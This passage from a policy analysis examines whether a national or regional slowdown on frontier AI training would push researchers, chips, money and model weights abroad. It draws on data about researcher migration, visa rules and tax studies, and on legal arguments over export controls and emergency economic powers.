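In 2026, several newspapers described a wave of senior AI researchers leaving the United States for China. VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời* relays their main statistic, which comes from the *Financial Times*. Three recruitment firms specialising in AI said they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from a handful the year before. The best-known cases are Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's work on language models, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent.

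The named moves are well documented, but the total of more than thirty is weak evidence of a trend. It comes from three recruitment firms, which gain when employers believe that talent is moving, and nobody else appears to have checked it. It also leaves out everyone who moved without the firms' help, so a rise could partly reflect growth in their business. The seniority of those counted is also uncertain. InfoCom calls all of them "high-level", while VietNamNet just calls them researchers.

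Thirty is also small compared with the number of people who could have gone. Ma and Yang's sample has about 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States. Since it covers 40% of the conference's authors, the full number may be around 3,100. If they returned to China at the same rate as Sheehan and Zhuang's group, about 1.7% a year, some 54 would go in a typical year. The recruiters' thirty could all be part of that usual flow, so they don't establish a surge. There may still have been one, since nobody has published a complete count for 2026.

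The reasons to return to China have probably become stronger. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that some Chinese companies let recruiters match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, which buy more in China. Local governments add housing subsidies and money for start-ups. According to the recruitment platform Zhaopin, the number of recent Chinese graduates returning to look for work at home grew by 12% in 2025 and has more than doubled since 2018. That figure covers graduates in all subjects, few of whom could build a frontier model.

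Fewer young Chinese engineers are leaving China. According to VietNamNet, an official at Tsinghua University said that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in the United States, down from 50% before the pandemic. Some people still leave, and Meta recently hired AI engineers from Alibaba.

Studies of Chinese companies' staff can make returning to China look more common than it is. The Hoover Institution examined 356 researchers who wrote seven papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home. But people who stayed in America were unlikely to write papers for DeepSeek, so the sample largely misses them.

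### American scientists after the funding cuts

The Trump administration's science cuts gave researchers in the United States a sudden reason to leave. The administration has cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants since January 2025, according to a tracker cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts*. In March 2025, *Nature* asked readers who work in American science whether they were considering leaving the country. Of the roughly 1,650 who answered, 75% said yes.

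Nobody knows how many scientists have left the United States, and an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in October 2026 says there is no way to quantify the change nationwide. The available evidence is partial. A coalition that campaigns for research funding found that more than half of US states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, though a state would count even if it had lost only one. A representative of the leading research universities said that almost any of them could name one or two top professors who had left. Physicists who finished doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. This evidence suggests that departures have increased, but that far fewer than three quarters of American scientists have left.

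Part of the explanation is that readers chose whether to answer *Nature*'s poll. A scientist who had been looking at jobs in Canada had more reason to respond than one who had never thought of leaving. Suppose 1,200 scientists saw the poll and only 300 of them, a quarter, were considering leaving. If 9% of those 300 responded and 1% of the other 900 did, the poll would get 27 yeses and nine noes, which is 75% yes. The real difference in response rates is unknown, so we can't work out from the poll how many scientists were considering leaving.

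People can also consider a move without a job offer, but they usually need one to go. The scientists the Associated Press interviewed all had something definite to go to. Halley Froehlich, who studies seafood and climate change, left the University of California, Santa Barbara, for Helsinki with about $3 million in guaranteed funding over five years. James Letts and Maria Maldonado, married biologists at the University of California, Davis, went to Monash University in Australia, which recruited them both. Foreign universities cannot make offers like these to most of the people who might accept them. Many other scientists have stayed and looked for new funding, or taken jobs in industry.

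The cuts are probably better evidence about academics than about the engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose salaries do not depend on federal grants. Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left the University of California, Berkeley, to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua.

### How strongly inventors respond to taxes

Economists' most precise estimates of how policy affects where talented people live come from studies of taxes, because governments change tax rates often and by known amounts, and patents record where inventors live over many years.

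The usual measure is the elasticity with respect to the net-of-tax rate, which is the share of each extra dollar that a person keeps after tax. It gives the percentage change in the number of people living somewhere when that share changes by 1%:

elasticity = % change in number of people ÷ % change in share kept

In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva used patent records from 1977 onwards to study "superstar" inventors, roughly the top 1% by the influence of their patents. They estimated that when the share of income left after tax falls by 1%, a country has about 1% fewer foreign superstars but only about 0.03% fewer of its own. If a country raised its top tax rate from 40% to 50%, the share left after tax would fall from 60% to 50%, or by about 17%, and the country would have about 17% fewer foreign superstars but only 0.5% fewer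 of its own.

Among the 3,514 US-based researchers in Ma and Yang's sample, the same tax rise would mean about 380 fewer people with foreign first degrees and about six fewer with American ones. This is only an illustration, since most NeurIPS authors are not superstars and some with foreign degrees have become American citizens. These losses would include both people who left and people who decided not to come. Still, the contrast agrees with the evidence from actual moves. Foreigners account for most of the response, and many Americans would stay even if staying became noticeably less attractive.

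The study also found that superstar inventors who worked for multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes, perhaps because they could transfer to a foreign office without changing employer. Inventors responded less to taxes in a country where their employer did a larger share of its research. An AI company with most of its researchers in San Francisco should therefore lose fewer people than one with large laboratories on two continents, such as Google DeepMind.

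*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studied moves between US states by scientists in the top 5% by number of patents. It found a long-run elasticity of about 1.8 for personal income tax. This number is not directly comparable with the other two because it measures the flow of people between two states rather than the number living in one. If 100 of these scientists moved from one state to another each year, and a tax cut in the second state raised their after-tax income there by 5%, about 109 a year would eventually move. Scientists can move between states without a visa and often without learning new customs, as AI researchers could if a single state imposed a slowdown.

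### Why a ban might push harder than a tax

Employers can compensate a valued researcher for higher taxes by raising her salary, but a higher salary wouldn't let her do training runs that a ban had made illegal. AI also changes so quickly that someone who spent a year away from frontier work might find much of her expertise out of date, which gives her a reason to leave early. A ban would also stop whole teams on the same day, making it easier for them to leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

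But a ban could drive out fewer people than a tax, because some would switch to permitted work and the rest would have fewer places to go. The countries in Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva's study were rich and already had companies that could employ a superstar inventor, whereas few countries have a company that could train a frontier model.

We can't tell from the tax elasticities which effect is larger without knowing what share of her income a researcher would give up to keep doing frontier work. If the share were half, and the elasticities held for such a large change, the number of foreign superstars would fall by half and the number of domestic ones by about 2% (1 − 0.5^0.03). If it were a tenth, the falls would be 10% and 0.3%. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably varies enormously between people who want to build superintelligence and people who work mainly for the money.

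None of the moves described here was a response to a ban. Inventors who faced higher taxes could legally keep inventing. American scientists who lost their grants could continue the same research if they found another funder. Chinese researchers in the United States endured suspicion and visa delays after 2018, but most could still work on frontier AI.

Mass layoffs are closer to a pause in one respect, because they also take work away from many people at once. Mint reported that Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based, when the company announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff. Recruiters like him would presumably arrive just as fast after a pause. But the people Meta laid off could look for the same work at another American company, which they couldn't do under a national ban.

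## Visas and recruitment in the countries they might go to

A researcher on a work visa who loses her job may soon lose her right to stay in the country. A slowdown that led to layoffs could therefore force out people who support it and want to stay. Where they went would depend partly on which countries would admit them quickly.

### When an H-1B holder loses her job

An H-1B visa lasts three years, can be renewed once, and depends on a particular employer. If a slowdown closes a researcher's project and her company moves her to safety work, she can usually stay. If the company lays her off, she has a grace period of up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay ends if that is sooner. Fragomen's *United States* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm, adds that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse the grace period. DHS rarely did either until recent months,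 but refusals are becoming more common.

The 60 days usually start after the last day for which the worker is paid, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani. A company that halted its frontier projects could probably give foreign staff more time by keeping them on the payroll.

The National Law Review lists four ways for a worker to stay beyond the 60-day grace period. A new employer can petition for her, or she can apply for another temporary status, a green card, or a work permit based on "compelling circumstances". A petition from a new employer is usually the best option, because the worker can generally start the job as soon as the immigration service receives it, as Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* explains. If nobody files anything in time, she must leave.

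After an ordinary layoff, a good AI engineer can probably find a new visa sponsor within 60 days. After a national pause, many specialists would be looking at once and would have to settle for other AI work, for example at a bank or a drug company. Those who specialise in very large training runs might have more trouble finding such work.

Recent graduates working on student visas have more time. They can be unemployed for a total of 90 days in their first year, or 150 days over three years if they qualify for the extension for science and technology graduates, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*. Many people waiting for a green card depend on a separate work permit, and the government no longer extends most permits automatically while it considers a renewal. They may have to stop working the day after the old permit expires, according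 to Dickinson Wright's *Preventing Work Authorization Gaps* (2026).

On 11 September 2026, DHS proposed a rule that would abolish the grace period, so an H-1B holder and her family would lose their status the day after her job ended. She could return if a new employer petitioned for her and the government approved it. El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* reports that DHS had not issued a final rule after comments closed on 10 November.

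DHS has proposed ending the 60-day grace period for H-1B workers who lose their jobs, arguing that a visa granted for a job should end with the job. It presumes that employers will either hire equally qualified Americans or petition for the foreign workers again, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, wants DHS to withdraw the proposal. On its behalf, Shen (2026) argues in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* that a new employer would have to wait for the petition and visa to be approved and for the worker to return to the US, and that some workers would take jobs in other countries instead.

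Layoffs could also affect foreign researchers who keep their jobs. An H-1B holder normally has to leave after six years unless her employer has started the green card process. On 17 November, the Department of Labor proposed to stop companies from taking the first step in that process if they have recently laid off people in a similar occupation at the same site (Masuda, Funai, Eifert & Mitchell, *Business Immigration Monthly*, 2026). At present, such a company can apply if it notifies the people it laid off and considers them for the job.

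### How many people a slowdown could expel

More than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. That figure is several years old, but Ma and Yang's data on first degrees suggest that the share is still above half. The share can be higher in elite teams. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China.

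Many immigrants are safe from expulsion because they are citizens or permanent residents. Among all workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 48% of those born in China and 59% of those born in India were not US citizens in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026). Some of these non-citizens had green cards.

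The number with H-1B visas is much smaller. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, estimates in *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* that H-1B holders make up 4.3% of the US AI workforce, and that about 1,000 AI workers received the visa in fiscal year 2024. The estimate leaves out university researchers and people with other employer-dependent visas, such as the O-1 for extraordinary ability. The share of staff with such visas may well be higher at frontier companies.

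Suppose the restricting country has 2,000 frontier researchers, as in the earlier example, and 15% of them (300) hold visas that depend on their employer. If a pause led companies to lay off a quarter of their researchers, 75 visa holders would lose their jobs. If half of these found a new sponsor in time, about 38 would have to leave. With EIG's share of 4.3% instead of 15%, only about 11 would have to leave. Without a grace period, nearly all 75 would have to leave, at least for a while.

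People who have to leave quickly will mostly go where they need no visa, which usually means their country of citizenship. Indians receive over 70% of H-1B approvals, according to Financial Express' *Laid off on H-1B?*. India has few companies that could employ them to work on frontier models, so their departure would at first add little to progress abroad. A Chinese citizen forced to leave the United States despite wanting to stay could go straight to a company such as Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, and would then be working in the country whose progress the United States fears most.

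### Ways into other countries

Several governments have created visas for people like these. The table gives the terms as of 2025, but governments often revise their fees and salary thresholds.

| Route | Who qualifies | Employer needed? | Time, cost and uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent visa | Leaders and promising people in research or technology, usually with an expert body's endorsement | No | Up to 8 weeks for endorsement, then about 3 weeks for the visa; £766, plus a health charge of £1,035 a year |
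| Canada's Global Talent Stream | People with a skilled technology job offer | Yes | About 2 weeks for the employer's approval and 2 for the permit; the employer pays C$1,000 |
| EU Blue Card | Graduates, and some experienced IT workers, with a job above a national salary threshold | Yes | Up to 90 days; fees vary by country; about 89,000 issued in 2023 |
| China's K visa | Young science and technology graduates | No | Opened in October 2025; the rules left it unclear whether holders could take ordinary jobs |
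| UAE golden visa | Scientists, other specialists, investors, and employees who earn at least about $8,200 a month | Depends on the category | Lasts up to 10 years; Dubai issued about 158,000 in 2023, many to investors |
| Singapore's ONE Pass | People who earn at least S$30,000 a month, or have outstanding achievements | No | Lasts 5 years and lets the holder change jobs freely |

Senior researchers at American AI companies would easily meet most of the salary thresholds. Time could be a bigger problem. A British visa can take 11 weeks (77 days) from the first application, which is longer than the 60-day American grace period. A laid-off researcher who applied on her first day without work might have to wait for the decision in her home country. Canada's process could fit within the 60 days if she already had a Canadian job offer.

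In July 2023, Canada offered H-1B holders work permits that did not require a job offer. It capped applications at 10,000 and reached the cap within two days. This shows that many H-1B holders wanted the option to leave the United States, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI. EIG found that only 1.12% of H-1B approvals in 2024 went to AI workers. If the applicants were similar, about 110 of them worked in AI. Some applicants probably wanted the permit as insurance and never moved.

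Governments offer money mostly to academics. The European Union announced €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers through "Choose Europe". Canada's 2025 budget promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, or up to about C$1.7 million each. That could fund a biologist's laboratory for years, but a researcher who wanted to keep training frontier models would need the backing of a company with vastly more money.

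### Jobs that move without an emigrant

Companies can also respond to visa limits by hiring abroad. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) studies how often this happens, using visa records and confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals from 1994 to 2014.

She first looked at 2004, when the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies had not reached the old limit, but they have reached the new one every year since. If the cut pushed jobs abroad, companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers should have expanded their foreign subsidiaries more than companies that had not applied for any. The two groups had grown at similar rates abroad before the cut. Afterwards, employment at existing foreign subsidiaries rose 27% more in the companies that relied most on H-1B workers.

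Those companies might have expanded abroad for some other reason, so Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. The companies in her sample won about half of the visas they sought, on average, but some were luckier than others. If two similar companies each sought 100 visas, and one got 60 while the other got 40, any extra hiring abroad by the second would probably be due to the missing visas. Her results from the lotteries were consistent with those from 2004.

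The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every rejected visa, and the most international companies hired 0.9. In the lottery example, the unlucky company would hire about eight more people abroad than the lucky one, or 18 more if it were very international. Research jobs were the most affected. The extra hiring was concentrated in China and India, where most H-1B applicants come from, and in Canada, which has more welcoming immigration rules.

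Emigration data would miss these jobs, because the people hired in Bangalore or Vancouver may never have worked in the United States. A slowdown could therefore shift work abroad without causing a visible exodus.

But the 0.4 figure counts employees, so it is not a leakage rate. Eight new employees in India might make less progress than eight would have made at headquarters. Visa limits also leave the research legal, whereas a slowdown could forbid it and might bind a company's foreign subsidiaries too. If the law did not cover subsidiaries, a company might move more work abroad than the visa results suggest, because it could not continue the work at home even with American staff.

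Some companies could also move research abroad more easily than others. Glennon notes that American multinationals spent 85% of their research and development money in the United States in 2018, partly because tacit knowledge is hard to transfer over long distances. Google could expand its existing AI laboratory in London, whereas a company with no laboratory abroad would first have to build a team there.

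### Where a researcher could get both a visa and frontier work

Canada and Singapore are fairly easy for a senior researcher to enter, but neither has a frontier AI company. The United Arab Emirates offers long-term residence and has the money to build large data centres. Its AI companies remain well behind the leaders, although access to enough chips could change that.

The United Kingdom is probably the best option for most nationalities. Its Global Talent visa does not require an employer, and Google DeepMind does frontier research in London. But Google is American, so a US slowdown might apply to DeepMind too. France has Mistral, an independent developer, though its models are less capable than the best American ones.

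China has several companies near the frontier, and its citizens can return without a visa. For most other researchers, the K visa removes a legal obstacle but does little about language, politics or distance from family. Some researchers born in China would need a visa too, because they became American citizens and China does not recognise dual nationality.

If Britain joined the slowdown or agreed to turn these researchers away, few places would offer frontier work to researchers who aren't Chinese citizens, so Chinese citizens would probably make up a larger share of those who left.

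### Visa rules that would keep people

A country that slowed AI development could easily prevent most forced departures. The United States could extend the grace period for people laid off because of the slowdown until, say, 60 days after it ended. DHS created the grace period by regulation and could presumably lengthen it the same way. However, as Shen points out, the grace period does not itself let anyone work, and few people could live on their savings through a year-long pause.

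A temporary work permit that did not depend on one employer would help more. The existing permit for compelling circumstances is too narrow, because it is mainly for people who have an approved green card petition but are still in the queue. A broader version could let laid-off researchers join a university, a safety organisation or a start-up without waiting for it to sponsor them. The government could also exempt layoffs caused by a slowdown from the proposed limits on green card applications.

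The United States could also give new H-1B visas to the applicants with the highest salaries, as EIG favours. EIG's simulation suggests that this would have admitted 3,330 AI workers in 2024, more than three times as many as the lottery did. The change could bring in people for the safety work that a slowdown is meant to allow time for, but it would not protect workers who had already lost their jobs.

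US policy is moving in the opposite direction. Besides the plan to end the grace period, DHS has proposed an extra fee of $103,265 for certain new H-1B visas, according to Pabian Law (2026). The fee might deter some researchers from leaving voluntarily if they expected to need a new visa to return. It could also keep out people whom a slowdown had forced to leave, even after the slowdown ended.

None of these changes would stop a researcher determined to work on frontier models from leaving. They would also have to be in place before a slowdown began, because making a rule can take longer than the 60-day grace period a laid-off researcher gets. DHS published its proposal to end that grace period in September and still had no final rule more than two months later.

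## Whether a frontier AI company could relocate

If a whole company moved abroad, its researchers could keep using its chips, money and model weights. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the US executive branch could easily stop such a move with its existing powers, and probably would. The paper considers a company that wants to escape US control completely, perhaps because of a restrictive federal law, and would therefore have to move its chips, money, intellectual property and staff abroad. Redwood's argument is much stronger for chips and money than for staff.

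### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern what may leave the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exporting includes "sending or taking" an item out of the country "in any manner". A company that ships its own chips to its own foreign data centre is therefore exporting them, even though it sells nothing.

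But although US export regulations cover everything in the United States, a company needs a licence only where a specific rule requires one, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. For the most powerful AI chips, such rules apply to China and certain other countries, as the Compute Law Blog explains. They also apply anywhere in the world if the recipient has its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for every destination, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the new requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. An American company could therefore probably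 ship its chips to Britain or Canada today without a licence.

BIS could close this gap in a day by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export without public consultation. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Congress could also act. Senator Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centres, which is separate from his superintelligence bill, would order a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*.

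A company could hardly evade such a ban in secret. Redwood thinks it would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand. Moving even one million chips in batches of 3,000 would take more than 330 shipments out of data centres that the government could easily watch.

Chips that the company already has abroad are harder to control. BIS can also demand a licence for moving them from one foreign country to another, which its *Part 734* counts as a "reexport", but a company that leaves them where they are exports nothing. The chips would become outdated within a few years, though, and Redwood expects that the government could stop the company from replacing them by threatening to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software.

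### Money

The U.S. government could restrict a company's foreign transactions under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA), a 1977 law in the U.S. Code. The law applies when the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Its section *Presidential authorities* then lets him freeze property, or block transactions, in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. This would cover buying a data centre from a foreign owner or transferring the company to a foreign parent. The president must report to Congress but does not need its approval. A company that completed a blocked transaction could face a civil fine of twice the transaction's value, and wilful violations are crimes.

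The law requires the threat to come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a company planning to leave San Francisco is at first a domestic problem. Redwood argues that past interpretations of this condition have been broad, and that frontier AI outside US control would probably meet it. This is plausible once a foreign government or investor is involved, but less so while the company is only making plans. The president also couldn't rely on an emergency declared for an earlier threat, because the text published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, requires a new declaration for each new threat.

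Redwood does not think the recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs weakens this power, because tariffs are taxes. IEEPA's text supports this reading, since its list of powers includes "prevent or prohibit" but never mentions taxing. However, the president could not use IEEPA to take over the company, because it allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

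A company that abandoned its American assets and left would have trouble even paying salaries, because any foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States would avoid it. It might also have to keep paying for compute it could no longer use. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* puts Anthropic's commitments to computing infrastructure at $518 billion or more over the coming decade and says the company can't cancel about 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion.

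### Model weights

Redwood's claim that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal overstates current law. BIS's list of controlled items has had no entry for model weights since BIS abandoned the *AI Diffusion Rule*. That rule would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, as The National Law Review explains. It also covered such weights when companies produced them abroad using chips under US control.

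The government has already shown how quickly it could add a restriction. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reportedly acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours of receiving the letter, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to a company statement published by MLex (2026).

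Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had the authority to do this, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. Sending the weights abroad is much easier to call an export, and Rozenshtein considers them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A letter forbidding Anthropic to move its weights to London would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the letter it received.

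Redwood suggests that the president could also use IEEPA to stop weights from leaving. Its use here is more doubtful because the act exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, which arguably includes model weights, since they are a file of numbers. Export law seems to be the better tool if the government acts in time. A company that copied its weights to a friendly country before any letter arrived might break no law, although the government could still try to cut the company off from chips and banks.

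### Staff

The president cannot use IEEPA to stop people from leaving, because the act exempts ordinary travel. Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but argues that what they remember would not be enough to compete with American companies, whether or not export law allowed them to share it.

Export law currently gives the government more power over foreign researchers who stay in the country than over those who leave. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in The National Law Review, reports that the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If the order had lasted, it would have kept them from working on the company's best models and given them a reason to look for jobs abroad.

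### Objections to Redwood's argument

The US government has often put business ahead of keeping AI technology at home. It lets American companies sell chips to data centres in the Middle East, and in January 2026 BIS added a policy of reviewing some advanced-chip exports case by case, according to the Federal Register. It might therefore let an AI company leave too. Redwood replies that chip sales earn profits for American companies and make other countries dependent on them, and that the government can stop the sales later. Losing a frontier company would bring none of these benefits and would be hard to reverse. This is a good reply about companies moving their headquarters, but the chips sold abroad are also available to any foreign company that hires American researchers.

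A company could also change its nationality but keep renting American data centres. Export law has not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American computers remotely. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to change this. The bill would still have to pass the Senate. For now, a newly British company could probably continue to train in the United States. Changing nationality would help it escape a slowdown that applied only to American companies, but not one that applied to the data centres. The data centres' owners would also remain under US law, and the government could pressure them to stop serving the company.

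Few countries, if any, seem both rich enough to support a frontier company and independent enough to resist American pressure. The European Union has the money but relies on American cloud companies. Canada depends on trade with the United States, and the Gulf states depend on American chips. China is the exception, but the US government would try hardest to prevent a move there, and few American founders would want one. A country that hosted very powerful AI might become more independent as a result, but the United States would have strong reasons to intervene before that happened.

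Whether the government would use its powers is harder to judge than whether it has them. Redwood expects it to block even a move to a close ally, for example by prosecuting the company's leaders. Some officials might be glad to see a particular company go. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic "out of our building", a reference to an earlier dispute over military use of its models. But officials who don't want to buy from a company may still not want another country to have it. A government that had just imposed a slowdown would have a further reason to intervene, because one company's escape would encourage others to try.

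Redwood's main conclusion therefore holds. A frontier company could not take its chips and money out of the United States against the government's will, and would lose its position if it left without them. The objection that staff can leave one by one also holds. It matters more for a slowdown than for Redwood's original question, because work can move abroad even if no company does.

### Foreign offices and new companies

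A company could shift projects to an office it already has abroad, or its former employees could found a new company there.

| | Foreign office | New company |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Projects, some staff, and jobs that would have gone to Americans | Former employees and their know-how |
| Who pays | The American parent | New investors |
| Access to the parent's or former employer's models | Yes, unless export controls prevent it | No more than other customers have |
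| What the US could do | Apply the slowdown to subsidiaries | Restrict chip exports or press the host government |

American AI companies' overseas offices are growing quickly, especially in London, where the companies are taking record amounts of space (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had about 200 staff in Britain in the spring, 60 of them researchers, and that OpenAI plans to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. Anthropic's new London office will have room for up to 800 people, according to Bursa's *Anthropic îşi extinde operaţiunile în Marea Britanie*. A full office with the same share of researchers would have about 240 of them. Anthropic also opened an office in Singapore in October but gave no headcount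 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

Other governments have tried to use American disputes to attract AI companies. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, British officials prepared proposals for a bigger London office and a stock market listing in both Britain and the US. Austrian politicians asked the EU to offer the company a "new home", although Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, questions how realistic that is. Anthropic expanded in London but kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

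A company with 240 researchers in London could shift a good deal of work there without an export licence for chips, because the researchers could use its data centres remotely. Redwood thinks that even a gradual departure would provoke a backlash, but American companies have expanded in London without an obvious one, perhaps because nobody sees the expansion as an escape. During a slowdown people would see it that way, and Congress could write the law to cover foreign subsidiaries. The June order applied to foreign employees both inside and outside the United States, which shows that the government can also reach a foreign office through its access to models.

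A new company abroad would be harder for the United States to stop, because it would have no American parent. Mistral is the best-known example. Its three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to start it in Paris, and the US government did not try to prevent them. They had already been working in Paris, so an American company's foreign office can supply the founders of a foreign competitor. Former staff can evidently build a serious company, but Mistral has not caught up with the frontier in more than three years, even though it has raised billions of euros and can buy American chips.

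Moving a smaller company is much easier. Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025, built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training clusters to leave behind.

### Threats to leave

AI companies have warned several times that regulation could drive them away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), in discussing how companies argue against regulation, cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Sam Altman withdrew the threat within days. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. OpenAI still sells its products in the EU and has opened offices in Paris and Munich.

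In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not help, because it covered any company doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. A milder California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco.

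These cases suggest that companies can easily threaten to leave without following through, so a legislature should probably discount such threats. But they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a pause, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 prevents a company from training a better model. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may be true of safety standards, but a ban on frontier training would give investors a reason to go elsewhere even if it were perfectly clear.

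Companies have more often responded to regulation by withholding products than by relocating. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It kept its AI laboratory in Paris. The rules that worried Meta applied to what it offered Europeans, so it could avoid them without moving researchers. A company could not avoid a ban on training by withholding products and would have to move the work itself, so decisions like Meta's are poor evidence that research would leave.

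### If only one state or Europe slows down

Nearly all the obstacles in Redwood's argument disappear if the slowdown applies in only one US state. Moving chips from California to Nevada is not an export, and IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions. A company might not need to move its staff, because engineers in San Francisco can run a training job in another state. California could still regulate any developer that does business there, as SB 1047 would have done, and few companies would give up such a large market.

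Plans for data centres already show how companies react to local limits. After Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships in November, Sunnucks interviewed Stanislav Kazanov of the consulting firm Innowise for *Data center diaspora*. By his count, 26% of the planned US capacity that Modo Energy tracks is in states whose incoming governor intends to halt such projects immediately. He expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land or sites with their own power supply before they go abroad. Some are also looking abroad. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre project in Malaysia the day after the elections, and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing mentions data centres outside the United States as a way to "reduce concentration risks". Another executive called this "diversification, not an exodus". If it continues for several years, however, American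 companies will have more compute beyond the reach of a domestic slowdown, which will weaken Redwood's argument about chips.

A slowdown confined to Europe would be even easier to escape. American companies could move their European projects to California, where they already have their headquarters and most of their researchers. European governments could not stop them by withholding chips or cloud services, since American companies supply most of both. Some European staff would need US visas to follow their projects, and others would switch to permitted work. Mistral would have to decide whether to move its whole business, but the United States would not try to keep it out, and American investors would probably welcome it.

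## Computing power as the limit on relocated work

Researchers who emigrate one by one leave their employer's chips behind, so what they achieve abroad depends on the compute they can find there. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 103,000 two years earlier, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

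### What a halted project would need

Experiments use more chips than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024, and that other companies show a similar pattern. Researchers try an idea on small models, then on larger ones, and discard most ideas along the way. A team with enough chips for one final run but none for experiments would have to rely on methods its members remembered from their old jobs.

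The final run is still enormous. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Suppose a relocated team found 35,000 H100s, which is 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The same run would occupy all of the team's chips for 11 to 17 months if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s, and longer if they were faster, as they probably were. The team would have no chips free for experiments during that time. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, it would pass the superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. The run would then be illegal at home, but the team would still be far from building a frontier model.

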